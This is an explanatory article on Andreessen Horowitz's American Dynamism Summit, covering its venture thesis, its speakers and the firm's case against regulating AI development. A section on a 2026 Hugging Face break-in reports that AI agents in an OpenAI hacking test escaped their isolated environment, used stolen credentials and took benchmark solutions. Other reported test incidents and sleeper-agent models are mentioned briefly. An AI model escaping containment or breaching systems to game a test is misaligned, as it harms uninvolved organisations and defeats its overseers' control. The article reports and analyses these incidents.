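# Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit

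## What the summit is and how it began

The American Dynamism Summit is a one-day, invitation-only conference that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) holds in Washington, DC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009, and "American Dynamism" is its name for investing in companies that it says serve the national interest, such as makers of drones, rockets, ships and batteries. On its event page, a16z says the summit brings together "builders, buyers, policymakers, and investors". The buyers are government agencies, above all the Pentagon. In an earlier description, a16z wrote of building bridges between companies, policymakers and government buyers, and did not mention investors.

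In Axios' *American Dynamism and its defense tech descend on D.C* (2026), David Ulevitch, the a16z partner who helps lead the practice, credited Washington with buying faster, working with startups and clearing regulatory hurdles. "A lot of that happens because you put people in the same ..." he added.

### Why a venture firm would hold it

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young private companies, mostly with other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families commit sums to a fund, usually for about ten years. The firm customarily earns an annual fee of around 2 percent of the fund, plus around 20 percent of any profit when the companies go public or are sold. On those terms, a $1.2 billion fund that doubled its money would bring the firm about $240 million in profit share, though a16z's own terms may differ. Most startups return little, so a fund's result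 depends on a few very large winners.

The government hardly matters to that result for a company that sells photo filters, but it can decide it for a company that makes missiles. In *Building American Dynamism* (2022), Katherine Boyle, the partner who coined the phrase "American Dynamism", wrote that these businesses are so heavily regulated that the government is "either a customer or competitor", and sometimes both. One large Pentagon contract can multiply such a company's value, but a ten-year wait for the contract can outlast the fund. Anduril, a weapons maker in a16z's portfolio, was raising around $4 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion, with a16z as one of two lead investors, according to Axios.

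A day of introductions costs very little compared with sums like these. In its statement for the latest summit, *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026), a16z openly promised to "champion pro-innovation policy" and to make introductions that get its companies' technology to soldiers and first responders. The firm also lobbies in the ordinary way. It has a financial stake in nearly all the arguments made on stage, though that doesn't make them wrong.

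### From an essay to a fund

When Boyle joined a16z in 2021, the firm announced that she would work on "American Dynamism" but left the term largely undefined, as Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) admitted in *Investing in American Dynamism*. They published that note on 14 January 2022, the same day as Boyle's essay, and the two pieces launched the investing practice.

Boyle's essay is a reply to *The Decadent Society*, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat's book about a rich country with failing institutions, a stagnant economy, falling birth rates and a repetitive culture. Boyle agreed that institutions were failing, citing the withdrawal from Afghanistan as proof, but denied that technology had stagnated. She argued that the technology sector was the only part of the American economy that had kept growing through innovation for 25 years, and that it was already doing work that government used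 to do or ought to do. Her examples were Uber and Lyft filling gaps in public transport, Palantir helping the intelligence agencies, and private companies cutting the cost of launching a rocket. She concluded that national renewal would have to come from people founding companies.

The introduction to Noahpinion's interview *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist* traces the practice to Andreessen's April 2020 essay "It's Time to Build". Many of the investments were also in place by the day of the launch, including Anduril, the drone makers Skydio and Shield AI, and Flock Safety, which sells public-safety technology. Ulevitch, Boyle and Hsu (2022), in *American Dynamism Starts With People*, told readers of the practice's newsletter that the idea was not new to a16z and that the only change was a formal team with the firm's resources behind it.

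By March 2025 the American Dynamism practice had a dedicated fund of $600 million, according to *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025). Its second fund, in 2026, was just under $1.2 billion. That is a lot for one practice, but only about 8 percent of the more than $15 billion that a16z raised early that year.

### The thesis

Boyle's essay is mostly about government. The industrial argument that people now associate with the summit appears most fully in the firm's 2026 statement. It starts with the claim that American companies moved production abroad for decades while regulation slowed the production that stayed. In this account, much of the country's industrial base disappeared, along with the kind of job that let someone without a college degree raise a family.

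On this account, China makes that loss dangerous. a16z says that the United States once led in 60 of the 64 most critical technologies and now leads in 7, with China ahead in the other 57. The numbers match those of a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranks countries by their share of highly cited research papers. They are a reasonable warning about where the science is heading, but they don't measure which country builds better products, such as jet engines. In April 2022, Horowitz said nearly the opposite of what a16z says now. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank on technology policy, quoted him calling the idea that the country is behind China technologically one of the "big misunderstandings".

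The next issue is procurement, the way the government buys things. Long specifications and slow contracts favor the established defense companies, which know how to work the system, over newcomers that run out of cash while they wait. The firm says SpaceX and Palantir had to fight for permission just to compete for their first government contracts. Boyle had been pressing this point for years. In *How to Win the Fight for America* (Boyle, 2023), originally a speech at another defense conference, she recalled warning in 2021 that startups would give up on the military and take their ideas elsewhere if the Pentagon did not change how it buys.

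Boyle proposed startups as the remedy and gave three reasons. She argued that venture investors are better than government agencies at taking risks and watching results, that talented young people who might once have joined the civil service now join startups, and that the government has reluctantly understood that it needs modern software. Her evidence for the first reason is weak. She compared roughly $1 trillion of venture investment over two decades with $6 trillion for the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan, and attributed the difference in outcomes to incentives. But a portfolio of startups and a war have different aims, so a good return on startups is little guide to running a war.

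Newer evidence is better, though it comes from the firm. By a16z's count, old-line defense companies needed nearly 30 years to reach their first $100 million program, the first generation of startups that sold to the government needed 15, and today's need fewer than five. The examples are Anduril, at three years, and Saronic, which builds uncrewed boats, at a little less. Both are successful a16z investments, and the comparison leaves out startups that never got a contract. It also uses inconsistent measures, because Anduril's three years were to a "program of record", a program with its own line in the defense budget, which need not be worth $100 million.

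In her essay, Boyle wrote that some critics of the industry think software touches only the digital world, and that the country is wasting talented people on it while the physical world decays. She answered that the talent had already begun to move, and named aerospace, defense and transport companies that build physical things around software.

A harder version of the objection is that venture money will rebuild only the parts of industry that can produce the returns a fund needs, however much the nation needs the others. A venture fund needs a few of its companies to grow many times over within about a decade. Shipyards, mines and battery plants require a lot of capital, pay it back slowly and often earn thin margins.

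Boyle replied that capital had become plentiful enough for hard, expensive projects, and that investors had seen enough successes to want them. In 2026, Ulevitch added that the defense industrial base is "the anchor tenant of manufacturing", though not the only tenant, and that a fund twice the size lets the firm write bigger checks when it finds an exceptional company. The firm also points to Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio, which it expects to create over 4,000 jobs, and an expansion of Saronic's Louisiana shipyard, with a projected 3,270 jobs at an average of about $88,000 a year.

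This answers the objection for defense, where one very rich customer can eventually pay for the factory, but it is a weaker answer for other industries. Both of those factories belong to military suppliers, and their job numbers are forecasts. The practice's list of targets has also changed, roughly as a skeptic of venture capital would have predicted. In January 2022 it included education, housing and transportation. For the second fund, Axios listed aerospace, energy, defense and supply chains. The firm says that American Dynamism is more than defense, and now gives batteries, motors, chemicals and mining as examples.

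### The first summit

Housing was still a major topic at the first summit, which took place in November 2022. That date is inferred from several sources. On 7 February 2023, Ulevitch recommended videos from "our first ever American Dynamism summit" in a post that linked to a16z's *Autonomy & Defense Policy in the 21st Century* (2023). The same day, the firm released *Disrupting the World’s Largest Asset Class with Adam Neumann* (Andreessen, Ulevitch and Neumann, 2023), a conversation with the former head of the office-rental company WeWork, and identified it as footage from the summit in Washington. A day later, Gordon (2023), in *WeWork founder Adam Neumann’s new startup aims to make renters ‘feel ownership’*, placed that panel in November. Fast Company Middle East's *Adam Neumann talked about Flow for a full hour* also placed it in November and added that it had happened behind closed doors.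 No source establishes the exact day. The practice's newsletter of 8 November 2022 doesn't include a summit in its list of recent events, which weakly suggests a date later in the month.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, gave the keynote, which the firm released as a podcast episode, a16z's *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy with Palmer Luckey* (2023). According to the episode's summary of the talk, the Defense Department paid technology companies in the 1960s to create the processors that would later launch satellites and guide missiles, and half a century later, technology companies can and must move faster because America's adversaries are growing more aggressive.

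Anduril had already made the case in writing, under the same title, five months before the summit in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022). Trae Stephens is Luckey's co-founder and also a partner at another venture firm, Founders Fund. He attributes the trouble to incentives. The government writes a detailed specification, then reimburses the contractor for every hour of work, long before anything functions. If the project runs late, officials can cancel it and lose billions, or keep paying. Either way, the contractor has little reason to hurry or invent. The ten largest defense companies take more than 80 percent of the industry's revenue, and nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have a single bidder. Stephens also cited a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States takes an average of 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability, while China takes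 less than seven.

Anduril's alternative is to develop products at its own expense and sell them off the shelf. The company would start from the military's problem rather than a specification, ship early versions, find out where they fail and fix them. If a product fails, investors rather than taxpayers would in principle lose the money.

The diagnosis of the contracts is persuasive, and many people with no stake in Anduril share it. Some of the numbers are skewed in the newcomers' favor. Stephens compared the 1 to 4 percent of revenue that defense companies spend on internal research with the 10 to 20 percent that big technology companies spend, but the first figure excludes a great deal of research that the government pays defense companies to do under contract. His claim that a Tesla contains more AI than any US military vehicle is a slogan that isn't based on any measurement. Luckey made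 a similar claim about John Deere tractors in a16z's *Palmer Luckey on the Opportunity to Reinvent the Defense Industrial Base* (2023). That clip is from the same month as the summit videos and follows Stephens's essay nearly point by point.

In the session closest to AI, Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, and Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, discussed drone policy, with the author Jacob Helberg moderating. In its description of the session, the firm treated it as certain that autonomous weapons are the future of war. It left the panel to discuss how US drone policy has developed, what a modern military should look like, and how the public and private sectors should share investment and ownership.

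The other two sessions on record were about housing. Neumann spoke for 53 minutes with Andreessen and Ulevitch about Flow, an apartment company in which a16z had reportedly invested $350 million, its largest check to a single company. Neumann wanted renters to "feel ownership" of their apartments and receive some of the value they create, but did not say how. Fast Company Middle East was still unsure afterward what Flow was. Adena Hefets, who ran the rent-to-own company Divvy Homes, talked with Boyle in a16z's *Easing the Housing Crisis by Building Better Tools* (2023) about how government investment, "even regulation", could make innovation in housing easier. a16z had also invested in Divvy, and announced the investment in *Divvy* (Rampell, 2018).

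All four company founders and executives in these sessions came from businesses that a16z partly owned, and the one known legislator shared a panel with one of them. AI came up as something the military lacked and ought to buy. According to the firm's descriptions, none of the four sessions was about whether the government should regulate the development of AI models. That is unsurprising, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022.

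### The summits to date

The firm skipped 2023 and has held the summit every year since. Its event page lists no date for a fifth summit in 2027.

| Summit | Date | Venue | Best-known speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2022 | Washington, DC | Palmer Luckey, Marc Andreessen, Adam Neumann |
| Second | 30 January 2024 | Washington, DC | Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense |
| Third | 18 March 2025 | Washington, DC | JD Vance, vice president |
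| Fourth | Early March 2026 | Waldorf Astoria, Washington, DC | Alex Karp of Palantir; Jared Isaacman, NASA administrator; Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief |

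## The 2024 summit and the case against regulating AI models

For its second summit, on 30 January 2024, a16z brought many more speakers to the Waldorf Astoria in Washington. The agenda in a16z's *American Dynamism Summit* lists 13 sessions after the welcome. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, opened by discussing Replicator, a Pentagon program to get cheap autonomous systems to troops quickly. FBI Director Christopher Wray discussed AI and espionage. The five elected politicians were two Democrats (Governor Wes Moore of Maryland and Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts) and three Republicans (Representative Mike Gallagher, who had also appeared at the first summit, and Senators Todd Young of Indiana and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana). Hicks and Wray both served in the Biden administration, so the mix of parties was fairly even.

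The business speakers at the 2024 summit came from five companies, and a16z had invested in three of them: Anduril (Brian Schimpf), the crypto exchange Coinbase (Emilie Choi) and the health insurer Devoted Health (Ed and Todd Park). Jan Sramek came from California Forever, which wants to build a new city near San Francisco, and Andreessen was reportedly a backer. Mark Cuban had started a discount pharmacy, the only one of the five with no known tie to the firm.

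Nine of the twelve moderated sessions had a moderator who worked for a16z, even Choi's session on how Washington should regulate crypto. In the other three, journalists interviewed Hicks and Schimpf, and the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Andreessen. Moore's conversation with Horowitz, in a16z's *The Next Generation of Leadership with Governor Wes Moore* (2024), shows the tone. Moore listed Maryland's attractions for defense and technology companies, including a new AI adviser and a plan to speed up permits. Horowitz said that was good to know and added that he had "some companies."

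Only three sessions were largely about AI, and they took up roughly 70 minutes of the five and a half hours. An a16z partner gave a talk, the same partner interviewed a senator, and the firm's co-founder took questions from Cowen. Nobody on the agenda came from a leading developer of large language models or from a group that wanted to regulate them.

### The three AI sessions

Martin Casado, a computer-networking researcher turned investor, gave the talk. In *The Future of AI Is Amazing*, Casado (2024) began by asking why AI had not produced a wave of new companies, as the internet had, even though computers had beaten people at tasks such as recognizing handwriting for decades. He attributed this to cost. Older uses of AI often served small markets, needed special hardware or had to be right nearly all the time, and they competed with the human brain, which is cheap to run. The industry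 had invested $75 billion in self-driving cars over 20 years, and the economics of a robotaxi were still worse than those of an Uber.

Casado argued that generative models avoid these problems. He said an AI picture of him as a Pixar character costs a hundredth of a penny and takes a second, while a graphic artist might charge $100 and take an hour. He called this four orders of magnitude cheaper and faster, though by his figures it is a million times cheaper, or six orders of magnitude. He concluded that AI brings the marginal cost of creation to zero, as the microchip did for calculation and the internet did for distribution.

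This works best for pictures, where there is no wrong answer. Casado also applied it to questions about a complex legal document, comparing the model to a $500 lawyer, but a wrong answer about a legal document can cost a great deal. He expected demand to grow so much that AI would create more work than it removed. That may be true of the whole economy, but it is little comfort to the people who did the old work, like those in his own example who sat in large rooms calculating logarithm tables before the microchip.

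The talk set up the interview with Young, because the bigger the gain from AI, the more people lose by delaying it. Young and three other senators had organized the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door discussions between senators and outside experts. He said his colleagues had broadly accepted a need to regulate with a light touch.

Casado (2024), in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, said the internet had brought some truly new dangers, but that these "actually don't exist with AI" and people were projecting them onto it. One was asymmetry, because the more a country relied on the internet, the more it exposed itself to enemies who had nothing comparable to lose. Another was growth so fast that things could get out of control.

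Young did not challenge this. He agreed that some members of Congress were reviving old disputes over data, and he urged the audience to meet legislators before they voted. He wanted laws that ban bad behavior without mentioning the technology, though he allowed for exceptions. The agenda listed the session as "Why America Must Lead in AI Investment, Not Regulation". Young also asked for clear regulations, AI experts in the White House and every agency, and more federal money for research.

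At the end, Casado asked Young for his "P doom", the probability of a catastrophe for humanity. "Low, but not non-existent," Young said. He called such scenarios unlikely but very harmful, and said that the country needed to hedge against them, starting with much more study before it took any more burdensome step. Asked whether AI raised or lowered the risk, he predicted that it would cause some instability in the short run and reduce the risk in the long run. Studying the danger may itself depend on developer rules, because it would be hard to do well unless developers test their models and share the results, as the milder rules require.

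Andreessen stated the firm's position most directly in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), saying, "Don't regulate AI as a technology any more than you regulate microchips." He said the government should instead regulate how AI is used, and that it mostly already does. He thought the best thing about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was that it had not openly tried to kill the technology, and the worst was that it let about 15 agencies claim authority over AI in undefined ways.

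Earlier in the same conversation, Andreessen had worried that doctors' licensing rules and teachers' unions would "basically outlaw" AI in medicine and education. So he offered existing law as his answer to people who fear AI, though it was also one of his main complaints. These positions are consistent only if existing law is already stricter than necessary.

### The argument for regulating use

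Andreessen's brief argument has three premises: harm arises when someone uses AI, existing law already covers those uses, and rules on developers do more harm than they prevent. Matt Perault of a16z gives the clearest written version in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), where he compares an AI model to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't regulate how hammers are made. He also points out that Congress never regulated the internet's basic protocols, only what people did with them.

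Casado offered a closer precedent in *AI Safety Regulations*, a long debate with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Early in the internet's history, programmers published tools that scanned computers for weaknesses, and some of the tools could also exploit them. When criminals used the tools, the authorities pursued the criminals rather than the toolmakers. Defenders built a good part of the modern security industry on the same tools.

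Labenz objected that developers train AI models rather than engineer them, and often don't know what a model can do even when they release it. Casado replied that nobody understood what the internet would do either. Labenz made a stronger argument about AI agents, which act with little supervision. He argued that a company selling an agent for making phone calls should have to make sure it refuses plainly criminal requests. Casado called that "totally fair", though he then seemed to narrow the duty to products whose main use is criminal. Even so, it was a concession. Unlike a hammer, an agent can refuse a request, and whether it does depends largely on its maker.

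Perault wrote that statutes on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive business practices contain no exception for AI, and that prosecutors may need money and technical training but seldom a new law. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which a16z published later, is more cautious. It proposes that the Justice Department and other agencies look for gaps in existing law, and accepts that Congress may need to fill them.

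The main argument against rules for developers is that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup can't. Perault therefore expected such rules to protect the biggest developers from competition while doing nothing to stop a fraudster. Casado added that legislators define AI so broadly that the definitions cover nearly all software, and that the computing power used in training doesn't correlate with danger. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, from January 2026, Casado, Perault and the firm's chief legal officer argued for delaying development rules until people better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what was already possible.

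These worries are sensible, but the claim that regulation "costs more than it prevents" needs estimates of the cost of compliance and the harm prevented, and Perault gave neither. Whether the claim is true surely depends on the rule. Requiring a license for every model would badly hurt small companies, but they would hardly be affected if only the few developers with the most capable models had to report serious accidents.

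### An AI-designed drug

Andreessen's example for Cowen was a drug designed by AI. A startup that uses a model to find a promising molecule can't legally sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, just as if a chemist had found the molecule. The FDA judges the evidence that the drug is safe and works, and who or what designed it makes little difference to that judgment. The model poses no danger to patients and the law already covers the drug, so a license for the model would add cost without making the drug safer.

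All three premises hold here, but mainly because drug law is so strict. The FDA makes companies test a product and get permission before release. This is the kind of rule a16z opposes for AI models, applied one step later, to the product. Where no agency has to give permission first, "apply existing law" usually means punishing someone afterward. That is often enough for fraud, but it is much less reassuring for a catastrophe of the sort Young wanted to hedge against, or for harm that happens before there is a product to approve.

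### The break-in at Hugging Face

That second kind of harm occurred in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its own models' hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym, and no customer was involved. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block hacking to see the most the models could do.

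The test environment had no direct internet access, only a link to a server that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. Using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, they got into Hugging Face's production database and took the solutions. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to do it.

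This appears to refute the premise that harm arises in use. a16z's supporters can answer that OpenAI *was* the user, since it had given a powerful model a hacking task. That is a reasonable reading, but it removes most of the distinction between regulating models and regulating their use. If testing an unreleased model counts as use, then rules about how developers test and contain their models are also use-based rules, and a16z has much less reason to object to them.

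Existing law might still be enough. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is an awkward fit because it depends on human intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest it could apply through a clause on people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage. They argue that switching off safeguards while leaving a network link open could count as reckless. But the clause also requires intentional access, and OpenAI's staff apparently intended the agents to stay inside.

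The best precedent for prosecutors is *United States v. Morris*, in which a federal court upheld Morris's conviction for the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and did damage without further instructions. Morris, though, released the worm on purpose. Casado likes to cite it as a danger that the internet survived without rules for the people building it.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes a recent ruling that points the other way. A federal appeals court held that the AI company Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers when customers send its shopping agent there, and warned against stretching the statute to new technologies. The facts are quite different, since OpenAI had no customer to point to, and the ruling left contract and tort claims open.

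a16z's reply is strongest on those claims. The firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* presumes that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to do, unless the developer is clearly at fault. OpenAI both built the models and prompted them, so it is the obvious defendant either way. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, under old laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI answered that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

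The suit also shows the limits of relying on liability, which requires a victim or an official to find out what happened. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reported the state's allegations that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had refused to give details of all the incidents. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic found in July that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests, and two of the organizations had not noticed. The a16z guide would encourage developers to report failures by shielding those reports from liability. That would help, but a developer could still stay quiet about an embarrassing failure.

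The penalties may also be too small to deter anyone. California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, although it could count many more, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices. The guide would weaken deterrence further by capping damages, setting a time limit on claims, and letting public officials rather than private victims sue over harms from AI development. These proposals make it hard to argue that lawsuits remove the need for rules on developers.

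*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices. If the state wins, the judge could still impose a rule on an AI developer, but it would apply to only one company and come after the damage was done.

It is less clear that a rule written beforehand would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI considered its test environment highly isolated, and a regulator with a checklist might well have agreed, because nobody knew about the flaw. But California alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. If that is true, a duty to report escapes, or to stop testing after one, would have had a decent chance of preventing the attack, and it would have cost startups almost nothing.

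### Security and open-source AI in 2026

The break-in also undercuts Casado's claim that the internet's special dangers don't exist with AI. In the debate with Labenz, he had asked for examples like the Morris worm and said that AI had none, but it now has some. Even his point about asymmetry seems to apply to AI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face traced the intrusion to its system for processing datasets, a place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

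Andreessen defended open-source AI to Cowen on security grounds. He said companies used to hide their code so that attackers couldn't find the flaws, but the flaws were still there, and someone such as a janitor with a USB stick could easily steal the code. He argued that it is safer to publish the code, build it to stay secure even when attackers can read it, and let many people look for mistakes.

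For ordinary software, that is close to conventional wisdom, and the break-in supports it. OpenAI reported that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code, so keeping code secret now offers even less protection than it did. But people who download an open-source AI model mainly get its weights, billions of numbers that nobody can check line by line. Labenz gave the example of "sleeper agents", models with harmful behavior hidden inside them. People usually fear that someone will strip out an open model's safeguards and misuse it. Letting more people inspect the weights doesn't prevent that, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

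The best evidence for a16z's conclusion is Hugging Face's experience investigating the attack, which has little to do with the "many eyes" argument. When the company tried to analyze it with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company makes money from open models, but its account is specific and plausible. Attackers would also value a model that doesn't refuse, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

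GLM-5.2 is also Chinese, which complicates Andreessen's claim that open-source AI is good for national security. In 2024 he said the leader in open models was probably Mistral, a French company. By a16z's own count in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, 80 percent of developers who build with open-source AI tools now use Chinese ones. The firm sees this as a reason to support American open models, and it may be right. But open release helps whoever makes the best open models, and so far that has not reliably been the United States. Five days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Horowitz was still calling open source critical for security in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

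Andreessen's prediction about defense has held up better. In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, an interview with Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he says that for every threat from AI "there is a corresponding defense that has to get built". Hugging Face had built such a defense, with AI-assisted monitoring that flagged the intrusion and AI agents that then worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. By then, though, the intruders had collected credentials and spread through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day.

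## The 2025 and 2026 summits: Vance, the Pentagon and Anthropic

By the third summit, on 18 March 2025, Donald Trump was president again, and the firm had friends at the top of the government. Vice President Vance, a former venture capitalist, gave the opening keynote at the Waldorf Astoria. He told the founders and investors that they now had an administration "working with you" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*).

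Vance mentioned that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was also attending that day. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of March 18, 2025* (Andrews, 2025) places Kelly Loeffler, the head of the Small Business Administration, in the front row. Andreessen missed the keynote because he had the flu. Two military technology officers, Alex Miller of the Army and Justin Fanelli of the Navy, recorded a podcast at the summit with an a16z partner. The episode, *How to Build with the Department of Defense* (Miller, Fanelli and Hay, 2025), attributes the Pentagon's slowness more to its culture than to its technology.

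### Vance's shared enemy

A month earlier, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vance had said he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and had warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. In Washington he summed up that message as embracing the future without fear, and said Americans should seek to dominate the new technologies. A journalist had suggested that the Paris speech highlighted a tension in Trump's coalition between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right". Vance called himself a proud member of both tribes and spent most of the keynote arguing that the tension was overstated.

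Vance argued that cheap labor hurts both populists and technologists. For 40 years, he said, American leaders had assumed that rich countries could keep designing products and leave the manufacturing to poor ones. But he said that places that make things get good at designing them too, because manufacturers and designers share ideas and sometimes employees. Companies that could hire cheap workers, abroad or among immigrants at home, also had less reason to invent anything. As a result, workers lost their jobs and the country became less inventive. On this view, populists should welcome new technology, and technologists should welcome tariffs and less immigration.

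The point about design is plausible, and Vance had a good example in shipbuilding. He said the United States now builds about five commercial ships a year, while China builds more than the rest of the world combined. His evidence on immigration was thin. He said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported a lot of cheap labor, citing Canada and Britain. But the United States also took in many immigrants over those decades, and its productivity grew faster than that of either country.

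The bigger difficulty is that machines can also be cheap labor. Vance approved of companies that automate because wages are high, and mentioned McDonald's ordering kiosks. At the 2024 summit, Casado had praised AI for doing an artist's work at a tiny fraction of the price. If cheap foreign workers threaten American wages, it is hard to see why software that cheap wouldn't. Vance quoted Pope John Paul II's encyclical on work to support the idea that technology should enhance the value of labor. In the same encyclical, the pope warned that technology can become almost an enemy when machines replace workers.

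### The bank tellers

Vance responded to this worry with the example of bank tellers. In the 1970s, he said, many people feared that cash machines would replace tellers, but the machines made tellers more productive. He said that more people now work in customer service in finance than when the machines arrived, and that they have more interesting tasks and earn more, though he didn't say whether their pay had risen after inflation.

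The early part of this story is true. The economist James Bessen, who popularized the example, found that an average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall. Then customers started banking on their phones and banks closed branches. The number of US tellers fell from more than 500,000 around 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023. Vance's wording avoided this problem because "customer service in the financial sector" covers far more people than tellers.

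So the example supports a less optimistic conclusion than Vance's. The cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks, but the phone took over most of them. Whether AI helps or replaces a worker probably depends on how much of the job it can do, and on whether lower prices bring in enough new business to replace the work it takes over.

The evidence on AI and jobs from later in 2025 was mixed. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Those occupations included customer service, which counts against Vance's argument. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In October, the Yale Budget Lab found no visible disruption of the labor market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both studies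 cover years when AI was much less capable than it was by 2026, so they may understate its future effects on jobs.

Vance acknowledged that AI brings "concerns" and "risks", but he proposed nothing to reduce them and turned immediately to optimism. He promised lower taxes, less regulation and cheaper energy for companies that build in America, along with tariffs and a crackdown on illegal immigration. His most specific promises were tax rules that let companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment, research and new factories. Congress passed all three that July. He tied only energy directly to AI, saying that a country must lead in producing power to lead in AI.

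### The 2026 summit

The fourth summit took place on 3 March 2026. The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran the weekend before, and Axios reported that the war had reduced the Pentagon's participation. Three speakers' appearances are well documented. They were NASA administrator Jared Isaacman, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

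Axios also reported that the 2026 summit was the first open to the press. A year earlier, anyone could watch Vance's speech live on the White House website, but Andrews was there to cover Vance rather than the summit itself. She was the pool reporter, who follows the vice president on behalf of the rest of the press corps, and the pool left soon after Vance did.

They came during a fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contracts that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that kill without human control). In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District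 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from some or all military contracting. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy, while using the Act implies that the military cannot do without it.

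Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 2 March, the day before the summit, Michael finished a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, the day of the summit. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day.

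Semafor reported that a leaked memo, in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and Trump, had spurred officials to carry out the threat. The memo may have hardened their attitude, but it appeared in the press on 4 March, after Hegseth had acted.

### What Michael said on stage

Michael gave his side of the story in an interview at the summit, which the firm released as The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026). He said he had a "holy cow moment" when he read the AI contracts he had inherited from the Biden administration. They contained dozens of restrictions, including one against using the model to plan an operation that might lead to a strike. Yet the commands responsible for the Middle East, the Pacific and South America were all using it, with no second supplier. In theory, he said, a model designed to turn off when someone broke the terms could stop in the middle of an operation and put lives at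 risk.

After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, a senior executive at the supplier asked whether the military had used its software in the raid. Michael was also alarmed by this question, which he compared to a stranger in a coffee shop telling you that he had seen your child at school.

Michael's argument from principle was that in a democracy, Congress writes the laws and the executive branch carries them out, so a company that thinks the law lags behind the technology doesn't get to decide for the whole country. He conceded that surveillance law may need updating. He also objected to Anthropic's "constitution", which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and said it couldn't bind generals. The a16z interviewer agreed, and found it "kind of crazy" that a company had a constitution at all.

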